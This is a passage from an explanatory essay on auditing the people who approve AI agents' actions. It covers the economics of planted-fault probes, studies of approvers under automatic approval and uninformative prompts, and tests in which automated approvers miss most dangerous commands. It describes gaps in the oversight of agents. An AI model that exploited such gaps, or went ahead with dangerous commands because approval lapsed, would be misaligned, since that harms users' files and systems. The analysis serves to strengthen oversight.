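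An audit is worth paying for only if declines would otherwise last. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, spell out two common assumptions of such cost models: only inspection reveals that a process has gone wrong, and the process does not correct itself. An approver's vigilance might recover after a holiday, or an incident might expose the problem. If a decline would otherwise last T weeks on average, and the audit and these other events are equally likely to end it at any moment of its course, the best rate is:

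best r = √(a × L × m / k) − m / T

If T is 10 weeks, the optimum in the invented example falls from 4.9 probes a week to 2.5, and the audit lowers the average cost from $400 a week to $296. If T is below 4.9 weeks, the best number of probes is zero.

Auditing is also not worthwhile if nobody will act on an alarm, or if approvals are so few that probes would make up too much of the approver's work. Five probes a week are tolerable among 100 proposals but not among ten. Where a single missed fault would be a disaster, measuring the approver is not enough, because even a vigilant approver is expected to miss some faults.

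If a pilot shows that approvers catch hardly anything, the organisation should fix that before it looks for further declines. Sending approvers fewer requests may be the best start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports, and that in 80 of those, actions went ahead under automatic approval. Some users chose that setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not its effect on the user's files.

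Warnings are unlikely to substitute for probes. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 73% of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they did not report approving actions more carefully. Even among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

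An automated check may also be better value than an audit. At an H of 80%, each hypothetical engineer misses one of the agent's own faults every five weeks, which costs $2,000 a week even without any decline. A check that caught half of those misses would save $1,000 a week, ten times as much as the audit in the example with a T of 10 weeks. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the trial where testers blocked 13.6%, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

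Other checks do much worse. In one set of tests in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an automated approver called TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands, but it stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 8.8% of their harmless counterparts. For another approver, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, those rates were 14.7% and 15.7%. Neither could tell harmful commands from harmless ones, so an organisation should test an automated check with probes and clean controls before relying on it. These tests cost little because software can review thousands of planted faults without taking up an engineer's time.
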